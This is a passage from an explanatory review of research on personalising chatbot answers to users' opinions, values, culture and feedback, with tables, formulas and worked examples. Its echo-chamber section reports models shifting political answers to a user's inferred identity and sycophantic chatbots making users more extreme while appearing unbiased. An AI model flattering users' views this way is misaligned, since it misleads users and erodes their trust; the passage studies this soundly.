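The table gives the percentage of unseen answers that each system predicted correctly. "Average" means the system used a vector or prediction for the population, and "individual" means it used the person's own answers.

| Dataset | Value model, average | Value model, individual | Steered language model, average | Steered language model, individual |
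|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food2D | 49.7 | 62.5 | 50.4 | 61.4 |
| World Values Survey | 72.7 | 78.9 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| PrimeX | 61.5 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.3 |

Knowing the individual helps in every case. On the World Values Survey, it helps the value model most on questions that divide people, where accuracy rises from 58.7% to 71.1%. But the steered language model gains only 1.6 points on that survey, reaching 64.9%, which is lower than the 73% a system would get by always giving the most common answer. VISTA has evidently learned a good deal about people's opinions, but most of it is lost in steering the language model. Putting all of a person's answers in the prompt did no better, at 62.3%.

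### How few answers are enough?

Hardly anyone would answer 130 questions to set up a chatbot, so VISTA chooses its questions one at a time, picking the one expected to reveal the most about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first.

On the World Values Survey, one answer gives VISTA 43.5% of the improvement it would get from a person's full set of answers, and two give it 70.1%. On average, it stops after about eight of the 131 questions, when it has 93.5% of the improvement. A few well-chosen questions are enough for this because people's opinions tend to be correlated. The main direction in which VISTA steers the model is religious traditionalism, which also predicts views on immigration and science.

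The improvement is modest, however. VISTA beats the best result of standard adaptive testing by 1.65 percentage points, which is about half of the full improvement, so the full improvement must be only about three points. On PrimeX, where opinions are less closely connected, VISTA gets 62.5% of the improvement by asking about a quarter of the available questions.

### From opinions to values

Surveys can also ask what matters to people in general, instead of what they think about particular issues. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory to measure how important each of 19 values is to a person compared with the others. From 959 Americans who completed it, they selected 152 with very different profiles. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which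 two values conflict.

Their method selects the values that matter both to the user and to the request. For each value v it computes

s = u × r

where u is the value's importance to the user, relative to that user's average, and r is its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose someone asks whether to leave an ailing parent for a prestigious job abroad. Caring for others has an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 1, so it scores 0.9. Security has an importance of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.5, and scores 0.4. Achievement is relevant but has an importance of −0.4, so it scores −0.4. Even if tradition is the user's most important value, it scores 0 if it has no bearing on the request. The system tells the model to favour the two highest-scoring values, here caring and security, and to give less weight to achievement.

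A language model then rated which values each answer expressed, and the researchers measured how well the order of those values matched the user's. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the model received | Match with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
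| The values selected for the request | 0.37 |
| The selected values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Demographic information, including political affiliation, made almost no difference. The value profile helped, but the improvement was hard for people to see. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the selected values on a six-point scale, the average rose only from 4.44 to 4.62. The best-matching method also produced somewhat weaker reasoning, which people rated 3.88 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for the ordinary model.

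### Does an opinion predict the answer someone wants?

Neither project asked users whether they preferred the personalised answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured consistency with a value profile instead, because a user's judgment would also depend on the answer's other qualities. Xu and colleagues counted a written answer as successful if it took the side the person had taken in the survey, and they acknowledge that survey responses are not the same as behaviour.

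In one of their examples, a respondent believed that the federal government should not be responsible for retirement income. The ordinary model introduced the subject as a debate and began to list arguments. The steered model wrote, "They have no business being involved in retirement income." The steered answer is better by VISTA's measure, but someone can hold that opinion and still want the arguments. PRISM's participants, after all, disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their values.

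In the approval ratings, an argument for the conservative side scored 0.26 higher among people on that side than among their opponents, and an argument for the liberal side scored higher among people on the liberal side by a similar amount. The gap for balanced answers was 0.01. These ratings suggest that if we know Dana's view on abortion, we can predict which one-sided answer she would prefer, but not how much she would like a balanced one.

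A general political label predicts even less. Most participants in that study took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. A developer who wants to know whether Dana prefers agreement or balance will probably have to ask her, or show her both kinds of answer and see which she chooses.

### The echo-chamber objection

The best-known argument against personalising political answers is that it would enclose each user in an echo chamber. In full, the argument has five premises:

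1. People choose answers that agree with them over answers that don't.
2. A system that adapts to those choices will tell people what they already think.
3. Hearing mostly agreement makes people's views more extreme and more certain.
4. People don't notice the slant, so they don't correct for it.
5. The resulting harm outweighs the benefit of giving people answers they like.

The evidence above supports the claim about people's choices when the alternative is opposition, but only weakly when it is balance.

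Many models already adapt to a user's politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models' survey answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also found that liberal and conservative user biographies moved models' positions in opposite directions.

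But developers partly decide whether an assistant adapts to its user. Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which the user revealed a political identity through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user and Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were able to adapt.

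The best evidence that agreement changes people comes from the experiments on sycophantic chatbots. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People also saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, which supports the claim that they don't notice the slant. Nobody knows whether these effects build up over months or disappear once people talk to friends and read the news. Human Progress summarises an experiment on non-political decisions in which advice from a flattering model even moved people away from their initial leanings.

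The final premise is a value judgment. One reason to accept it, according to Stray and colleagues, is that a society is better off with some information sources that all sides trust than with a separate source for each side.

### The reply from autonomy

Defenders of personalisation can answer that adults are entitled to choose their sources. We let people subscribe to a partisan newspaper, and it seems paternalistic to stop them from using a partisan assistant.

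The reply is strong when a user knowingly asks for such an assistant, but much weaker when a system infers someone's politics from votes on answers. A user who believes an agreeable chatbot is unbiased hasn't knowingly chosen a biased one. A newspaper also shows every reader the same pages, so critics can see what it prints.

A model's guess about a user's politics can also affect its answers on subjects where the user has expressed no preference. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a user's political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asking about unrelated topics. The answers changed with the user's inferred politics, and one recommended going to church, among other things.

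Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore call for informed consent that users can withdraw, and for telling people when an answer has been tailored to their values. Consent and disclosure would largely address the worry about unnoticed slant, but they would not help if public debate suffered because everyone knowingly chose answers that matched their views.

### The reply from style

The other reply is to personalise style but keep political content the same for everyone, as selective personalisation would allow. The sycophancy experiments give this some support, because the one-sided selection of facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. An assistant could perhaps be warm towards each user and still present the same facts to everyone.

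Style carries information about politics. Cichocka and colleagues reported in 2016 that conservative language favours nouns, and other researchers have inferred people's ideology from non-political social media posts. A system that learns only Dana's taste in style might therefore also learn something about her politics, and a language model that connects the two could start to adjust its positions.

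A related worry is that a model could learn a group's opinions from neutral conversations during training, an effect known as subliminal preference transfer. One experiment tested this with PRISM's unguided conversations, leaving out those about values and controversial subjects. The researchers trained four copies of a small language model, each on about 600 preference pairs from participants from one country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico). They then tested each copy's writing style and its answers to the opinion questions in GlobalOpinionQA.

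The American and British copies differed slightly in style, with reliable differences on three of 22 features: how often they used colons, how often they used question marks, and how varied their vocabulary was. But a program trained to tell their texts apart was right only 52.7% of the time, while always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7%. No copy's opinions were reliably closer to those of its own country than to those of the other countries.

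This is mildly reassuring for personalising style, but the test was weak. The model had only half a billion parameters, the training sets were small, and the groups were countries rather than political camps. A more direct test would train a large model on the style choices of known liberals and conservatives, then check whether its political answers differ between the two groups.

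## What is cultural sensitivity in an answer, and can it be learned?

Suppose Meera, who works in Delhi, asks a chatbot how to tell her parents that she has accepted a job in Bangalore. The chatbot suggests telling them in person when she goes home for Diwali, speaking to her grandmother first, and hearing her parents' objections before explaining herself. It adds that the decision is hers and she doesn't need anyone's blessing. The answer is tactful and takes Diwali into account, but the last piece of advice is wrong for Meera if she wants her parents' blessing.

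Cultural sensitivity covers several things, and an answer can have one without the others. One is manners, meaning how politely or directly an answer speaks, or advises the user to speak. Correcting a coworker in front of others, for example, may be normal in one office and humiliating in another. Another is avoiding taboos, so that an answer neither offends the user nor leads them to offend someone else. A third is local knowledge, which is more factual and includes how much to tip in an American restaurant and what to wear in a Finnish sauna. A fourth is broad values, meaning what an answer treats as important, such as faith and family or reason and personal choice.

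Some parts of cultural sensitivity don't depend on taste. Bad advice about tipping is bad for every user, and a developer can correct it without knowing who is asking. Developers can also collect taboos from people who know a place. Zhang and colleagues mention the Aya red-teaming dataset, which has prompts in eight languages, some harmful anywhere and others harmful only in a particular cultural context. Manners and values are harder, because a person can know a custom and not want to follow it.

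In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a personal preference conflicts with a local custom, such as a guest in India who would like to start eating while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The country where the scene took place best predicted whether people chose the custom. The participant's own country mattered less, and age and gender had no significant effect.

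People agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that this is because familiar norms seem more negotiable. People may also agree more about scenes abroad because they default to doing as their hosts do, even when they know little about the custom. Under either explanation, a rule such as "Indians wait for the host" is a poor guide to what a particular Indian would do at home.

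### How narrow are the models' values?

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment project, published in July 2025 and since expanded, is mainly about values. It uses two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values (autonomy and tolerance).

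The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in proportions that matched each country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for advice on electronics for a five-year-old niece. For each prompt, they chose among four answers in their own language, or in English for half of the Indian sample. On a typical prompt, two answers took opposite ends of a value scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

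Zhang and colleagues scored each person's answers on two scales, from traditional (0) to secular-rational (1) and from survival (0) to self-expression (1). Balanced answers counted as 0.5, and a person's score on each scale was the average. In every country, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge where the answers fell. In English, all 21 models landed almost entirely in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales.

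However, the spread among people is partly noise. The two scales accounted for 70% of the prompts, so each person saw about seven prompts per scale if the prompts were evenly divided. The scores also exclude every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. A typical American's score on a scale is therefore based on about three choices. If someone made three choices at random among the other three answers, their score would typically be about 0.24 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. The models' scores are steadier because they average over all the prompts.

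The popularity of Llama's ordinary answer also makes the 41% harder to interpret. That answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, and many people liked it anyway, perhaps just because it was a good answer. The lean itself is well supported. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time, averaged across models. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

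### Why asking more people doesn't help

Developers usually generate the candidate answers for a comparison by independent sampling, which means running the model several times on the same prompt. If each run has probability p of producing a traditional answer, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

With p = 4%, this comes to 15%, the same as the average Zhang and colleagues found. In the other 85% of sets, nobody can choose a traditional answer. Showing such a set to 100,000 people instead of ten gives a very precise estimate of which secular answer they like best, but it doesn't reveal whether they would have preferred a religious one.

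A new set helps only when it contains the rare answer. A person who judges 20 sets would see about three with a traditional answer, which is very few for estimating one person's taste. The average also hides differences between prompts. If a model never gives a traditional answer to some prompt, p is zero for that prompt, and adding people or sets will not reveal the preference.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably produce more varied values. Sampling from many models doesn't help much either if they all favor the same values.

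Zhang and colleagues instead ask one model for several answers at once, telling it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes others of the same kind less likely in the set. When they sent GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every reply began "Of course!" and most then asked what was on the user's mind. When they asked for four replies together, one recommended a break and some human connection, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. Across the survey prompts, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

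### What the more varied answers taught a model

To test whether the variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues took opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o then simulated a person with a single value, such as one who always chooses the most traditional answer. The team trained Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. The table gives the win rates for the smaller Llama model trained by direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

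| Value to be learned | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Training a model for traditional values barely changed it when the answers were independent, even if they came from 21 models, but worked well when the answers came from a single model and were deliberately varied. Across two sizes of Llama and four methods, the varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with ten examples in its prompt.

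GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, which is a reasonable way to test whether a preference can be learned from a set of answers at all. But it chooses far more consistently than a person does, and by only one criterion. We can't tell from this experiment whether people with traditional values would prefer the retrained model.

Zhang and colleagues then used the technique to collect choices from real people. The Community Alignment dataset now has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of them are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In the opening turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, while the median for PRISM, counted the same way, was 19 comparisons in six conversations. At least ten people judged the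 answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare people's choices among identical answers. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

The study does not train a model on the Community Alignment dataset, so the improvements in the table are evidence for the method of generating answers, not for the dataset. The annotators are also an unusual group. They were better educated than their compatriots, and they had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which excluded most people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese. The varied answers also sometimes bring in a value unrelated to the request, as in the advice on sustainability that annotators disliked.

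### Do countries differ more than the people in them?

Inglehart and Welzel's scales separate countries well when people answer questions about God, abortion or national pride. In the YouGov survey, where people chose among answers to everyday prompts, the scales did not explain differences between countries, and the five countries' distributions looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were not political. An Indian and a French person may disagree about the importance of religion but still want the same kind of help with a blog headline.

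*Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports which language models professionals preferred for marketing tasks. Australians and Britons tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3. But the models' scores were close together in every country, and neither age nor gender changed the ranking significantly.

The closest test of whether country predicts an individual's views uses survey answers rather than choices between chatbot replies. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small language models play 685 real respondents from each of 30 European countries. The models answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and happiness, and Wang compared their answers with the respondents' own.

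Given only a respondent's age and gender, the models produced national averages that had no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03 across questions). Adding the name of the country raised the correlation to 0.52. A full profile of 20 facts, including income, education and political orientation, gave 0.44, so the extra detail did not help. Among people from the same country, the median correlation across questions between respondents' real and simulated answers was never above 0.03. Nearly all the variation the model produced within a country was random and changed when Wang ran it again.

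Demographics contain some information that the models did not use. An ordinary regression on five demographic characteristics reached a correlation of 0.21 with people's answers within a country. It therefore explains about 4% of the variation (0.21 squared), so even a method that uses demographics properly leaves nearly all the differences between people in the same country unexplained.

The models failed partly because they had to reply with a number and sometimes misread which end of the scale meant agreement. Labelling the ends in words raised the correlation for individuals from 0.01 to 0.08 on the questions Wang retested. Larger models may do better still, but *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports low scores for four commercial models on matching a country's values. Naming the country usually helped.

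### Book descriptions for readers in four countries

A developer can adapt answers to what a person says they value instead of their nationality. In *GRAVITY*, Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025) built profiles of readers that cover age, gender, country, favourite genres, personality, and opinions on 150 statements about values. They based the statements on the World Values Survey, Schwartz's theory, and Geert Hofstede's theory of how national cultures differ. For each reader, they generated about 1,000 artificial comparisons in which the option that fits the profile is marked as preferred. They trained one Llama model on all the comparisons, then gave it a reader's profile and had it rewrite book descriptions for that reader.

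To test GRAVITY, researchers asked 120 people, 30 each from the US, Brazil, Japan and India, to rank three descriptions of each of ten books: the original, one by GRAVITY, and one by TriAgent, which revises a description using a summary of the reader. GRAVITY's came first 61% of the time, TriAgent's 31% and the original 8%. People preferred GRAVITY's version to the original 87% of the time.

That 87% can't all be due to personalisation, because participants never saw a rewrite that was livelier but not personalised. Dey and colleagues tested one separately on 400 Amazon reviewers, with GPT-4o judging on each reviewer's behalf. The impersonal rewrite beat the original 63.5% of the time. Giving the writing model the reader's age, gender and country raised this to 68.5%, and GRAVITY reached 82.5%. If people judge roughly as GPT-4o does, much of GRAVITY's success against the original comes from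 better writing, some from values, interests and personality, and little from demographics.

The study also doesn't show whether the method works equally well in all four countries. Dey and colleagues combine the human results across countries, and their figures for separate countries come from GPT-4o. GPT-4o preferred GRAVITY's version to the original 86% of the time for Japanese readers and 79% for Brazilian ones. Including a reader's demographics improved results in Japan but slightly worsened them in India. Since GPT-4o had each reader's country as input when judging, these differences may reflect its assumptions about Japanese or Indian readers.

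The results for individuals are more encouraging. Each participant gave an opinion on only ten value statements, and GPT-4o predicted the rest. When people each checked five of its predictions, they accepted 84% overall, though accepting a prediction is easier than volunteering the same opinion. One older participant from Japan, who was very interested in other cultures, especially liked a passage about an Aztec festival. The participant's nationality alone would have given no reason to choose that passage.

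### Votes in French

Most preference data is still in English, but governments have begun to collect their own. The French arena compar:IA had gathered more than 600,000 prompts by February 2026, 89% of them in French. Termignon and colleagues cite a French share of 1.5% for LMSYS Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations from the site that became Arena. Visitors to compar:IA write nearly all the prompts themselves, so the data includes questions about French law, schools and food that a translated dataset would miss. The team is now extending the service to other languages, beginning with Danish.

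The compar:IA votes can improve a model's manners and local knowledge for French speakers in general. They are less useful for separating national taste from other influences. The site is popular in schools, so its most common subjects are science and education, and a difference between French and American votes could come from the questions people asked. Because compar:IA doesn't follow its voters over time, we also can't use the votes to measure how much two French people differ.

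### The stereotyping objection

Someone who knows that Meera is Indian might guess that she has traditional values and give her an answer about duty to her parents. The guess is unreliable, as the evidence on differences within countries suggests. Acting on it is also unfair to Meera, even if most Indians would like the answer, because she has to argue against an assumption that an American user would never face.

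Models already make assumptions of this kind. When Borah and colleagues had models choose between a custom and a person's stated wish, most gave the wish more weight in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Mistral-7B nearly always followed the custom, even when the guest and the host both preferred to ignore it. A helpful answer would tell a visitor what the custom is without insisting on it when nobody present wants to follow it.

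Defenders of group data can reply that a system must answer Meera even when it has no information about her own preferences. If it ignores her country, it will in effect assume the secular, self-expressive values that most models have by default. The average for her country is at least a guess based on people more like her, and the system can then correct it using her own choices.

We can write this reply as a formula. Suppose a system wants to place Meera on the scale from traditional (0) to secular-rational (1), and she has made n choices. A standard estimate is

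estimate = w × (average of her choices) + (1 − w) × (country average), where w = nτ² / (nτ² + s²)

Here τ is how much people within the country differ from one another, and s is how much one person's choices vary around their own average. Suppose the country average is 0.4, τ is 0.25 and s is 0.4. Before Meera chooses anything, the estimate is 0.4. If her first five choices average 0.8, then w is 0.66 and the estimate also rises to 0.66. After 20 choices with the same average, the estimate is 0.75, and her country's average has little effect on it.

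Now suppose the system sets τ at 0.05, which greatly understates how much Indians differ from one another. After the same five choices its estimate is 0.43, and after 20 it is still only 0.50. In these terms, a stereotype is a group average with too small a τ. A system can have the right average and still stereotype people, because it treats their choices as noise.

The reply therefore works well for a system that measures both the average and the spread from real people. It is much weaker for one that puts "the user is Indian" in a prompt and relies on what the language model associates with India. Wang found that simulated respondents varied only about 60% as much as real ones, and that adding details about the person did not correct the model's assumption about the country. Using the mean of a country's regional neighbours to estimate its average gave about a third of the language model's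 error.

People's real choices are a better source for the starting guess. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes two reward models fine-tuned on PRISM's data for particular countries. It uses scores from general reward models to filter and weight the examples so that a skewed sample has less influence. Wu and Bodhwani would use group labels mainly to define a population and check how well a model serves it, and they warn that a country is not the same as a culture. Many linguistic and religious communities cross borders, and Meera may have more in common with other software engineers than with her neighbours.

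Meera's choices also cannot correct the guess unless some of the answers she sees are not traditional. If a system starts from "traditional" and then shows her only traditional answers, it cannot measure her taste, just as independent sampling cannot measure the taste of people who would have liked a religious reply. It will record 20 traditional choices and become more confident in the wrong guess. To avoid this, it has to keep including some answers that it predicts she will dislike.

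## Why do a few choices reveal so little?

Meera may never make 20 choices between answers, because assistants usually show one answer at a time. To learn her tastes from ordinary use, a developer has to rely on other things she does or says. She might rate or rewrite an answer, which is a behavioural signal, or state her preferences in a setting, a survey or a written instruction.

| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
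|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | Which of the two the user liked better | The answers usually differ in several ways at once |
| Rating, such as a thumbs-up | Whether the user liked one answer | Few users bother, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed |
| Edit | Exactly which words the user changed | The change may suit another reader, or correct a mistake |
| Regeneration | The user wanted another answer | It doesn't show what was wrong, or whether anything was |
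| Follow-up message | What the user found missing | It may be a new request, or apply only to this task |
| Time spent | The user kept going | People also keep going when they are stuck |
| Setting | Which style the user selected | One setting covers many kinds of task |
| Written instruction | The taste in the user's own words | Users may not know their tastes or foresee when they will change |

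Edits are specific, but the reason for them can still be unclear. If Meera deletes every emoji from a draft email, she may dislike emoji or think that her manager does. Ratings can reflect things other than an answer's content. In the health-coaching service that *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) examines, answers that arrived within 10 seconds averaged 4.25 out of 5, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. A user who likes detail could therefore rate a detailed answer lower because it was slow.

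Time spent is especially hard to interpret. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Conversations in which developers sounded unhappy lasted about ten turns, compared with six when they sounded pleased and four when neutral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A long conversation may mean that the answers are good, that they keep failing, or that the user has become attached to the chatbot.

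### What today's assistants store

Developers of the main assistants let users state some preferences directly. ChatGPT has menus for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each with the options "More", "Default" and "Less", according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Users can also write custom instructions, such as "I like concise answers", an example from OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

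ChatGPT can also personalise answers without an explicit instruction. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, its memory feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can give OpenAI another signal by correcting a summary of what ChatGPT remembers or, in some cases, marking a source as relevant or not. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI may also use data on what users view, which features they use and when they submit feedback on an answer for personalisation. But the policy's examples of personalised answers involve memory and custom instructions, so it is unclear whether a thumbs-down affects that user's later answers.

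Claude's memory stores communication preferences along with facts about a user's work and life. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity by default, though users can choose to include them. This is close to the selective personalisation that Movva and colleagues recommend. But Claude can also search the past chats of paying users, so it may still find political views there that its memory leaves out.

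Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists feedback, written instructions, interaction logs, chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data Google collects. Google keeps staff-reviewed feedback for up to three years but disconnects it from the user's account. Google can use that copy to improve Gemini for everyone, but not to learn what the person who sent it likes.

Storing a preference doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT followed users' preferences 55.3% of the time in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Drift* that most users struggle to put complex preferences into words, and cite psychological research on the limits of introspection. A menu for warmth, for example, helps only users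 who have noticed that they want more or less of it.

### How often people give feedback

Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google developers for nine weeks. The developers rated only about 200 of their AI assistant's 36,000 answers (0.6%), roughly one rating for every two people. The sample left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so these were fairly regular users.

The team then had a language model judge the sentiment of the developers' messages. About 8% were positive or negative, which is around eight signals per person over the nine weeks, and nearly all of these were complaints. The model's labels matched human labels in 75% of the cases the team checked.

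Estimates of how often people give feedback in their messages vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset called WildFeedback, in which 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found 101 cases in 300 conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday exchanges with GPT models. They counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

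Much of the variation comes from how feedback is defined and who or what labels it. Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback, and all of their conversations had at least two user messages. WildFeedback detects feedback automatically, which can miss a lot. When GPT-4o-mini labeled Liu and colleagues' conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback.

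Only some of this feedback expresses a personal taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. The rest includes requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan, and comments that give a developer nothing to act on. The researchers discarded all of this because they wanted to improve answers for everyone, but a developer who wants to personalise answers would look there first. Even then, a request for a vegan recipe doesn't show whether the user is vegan or has a vegan guest.

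Researchers disagree about whether feedback in messages is too noisy to be useful. When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to train a model, its answers improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful but AI judges miss the improvement. In their tests on real conversations, a small model fixed the problem a user had raised 53% of the time when given the feedback and 26% without it. For a larger model, the figures were 89% and 70%. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one.

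These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. In any case, fixing the current answer is easier than learning the user's preferences, because a complaint can show clearly what the user wants changed now but be a poor guide to what they will want next week.

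People's complaints are also often vague. Sharma and colleagues quote "The flow is not natural" and "wrong" as typical examples. They interviewed 16 regular users and found that people give poor feedback partly because they can't verify an answer or don't know how to describe what is wrong with it. They then built an interface to help with these difficulties, and 20 people who tried it gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

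### How many choices would be enough?

Participants in PRISM supplied far more judgments than the developers at Google, but still only 19.5 comparisons each on average, by Kim and colleagues' count. Counting every possible pair of rated answers raises the average to about 45, but some of those pairs are redundant. If someone ranks four answers, the three comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other three. For their experiments on PRISM, Kim and colleagues selected six people with more than 50 pairs each.

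To see how far such numbers go, suppose a user picks the longer answer with probability p, and we want to distinguish this user from an indifferent one, who picks it half the time. The number of choices we need is approximately

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a taste in an indifferent user to 5%, and the 0.84 gives us an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting the taste from 20 choices.

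| How often the user picks the longer answer | Choices needed | Chance of detection with 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 6% |
| 60% | 194 | 13% |
| 75% | 29 | 62% |
| 90% | 10 | 99% |

Ana, whose weight on length is +0.4, is in the 60% row, as is the average Arena voter when one answer is about three times as long as the other. A few choices can therefore reveal a strong taste, but not a common, moderate one. If ratings were the only data and each counted as one choice, collecting even 29 from one developer, at the rate Google's developers give them, would take more than nine years.

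Statistical significance is a stricter standard than a developer needs, because a developer only needs a better guess than before. Suppose all users pick the kind of answer they favour 60% of the time, and we guess each user's taste from the majority of 19 choices. We will guess correctly for 81% of users. Whether that is good enough to act on depends on how common the taste is.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 9% of users prefer shorter answers. If so, among users who pick the shorter answer in most of their 19 choices, only about 30% really prefer shorter answers. The rest like longer ones but happened to choose against their taste more often than usual. An estimated 42% of users dislike tables, so about 76% of those who choose against tables in most of their 19 choices would really dislike them. A system should therefore require more evidence before it concludes that someone has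 a rare taste.

A model should also require more evidence for each taste when it checks for many at once. If it tests an indifferent user for 20 tastes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it will on average find one taste that the user doesn't have.

### One choice, many explanations

These calculations assume that length is the only relevant difference between the answers. Suppose instead that answer A is longer and warmer than B, has a bulleted list and an emoji, and hedges more. Meera picks A. If she either likes or dislikes each of these five features, and all five matter to her equally, there are 32 possible combinations of tastes. In 16 of them, she likes at least three of the features and would pick A. Her choice rules out the other 16 but doesn't show whether she likes emoji.

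A comparison provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025, *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*). Meera would therefore need at least five perfectly consistent choices, between well-chosen pairs, to reveal which of the 32 combinations is hers. Real choices are noisy, and the error in estimating a person's tastes from them grows in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of comparisons. Estimating 20 tastes as accurately as five therefore takes about four times as many choices. Yao and colleagues show that fewer choices are enough if only a handful of the features matter to the person, and some methods exploit this.

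If every longer answer Meera sees also has a bulleted list, a developer can't tell from her choices whether she prefers length or lists, however many choices she makes. To separate the two preferences, the developer has to show her long answers without lists or short ones with them.

### What people ask about and when they respond

Users decide when to give feedback, and they are more likely to give it when something goes wrong. Suppose a user is happy with 90% of answers, and gives a thumbs-up to 0.2% of those and a thumbs-down to 4% of the others. The user then rates about 0.6% of all answers, as Google's developers did, and 69% of the ratings are negative. A developer who relied on these ratings alone would wrongly conclude that the user was unhappy with most answers.

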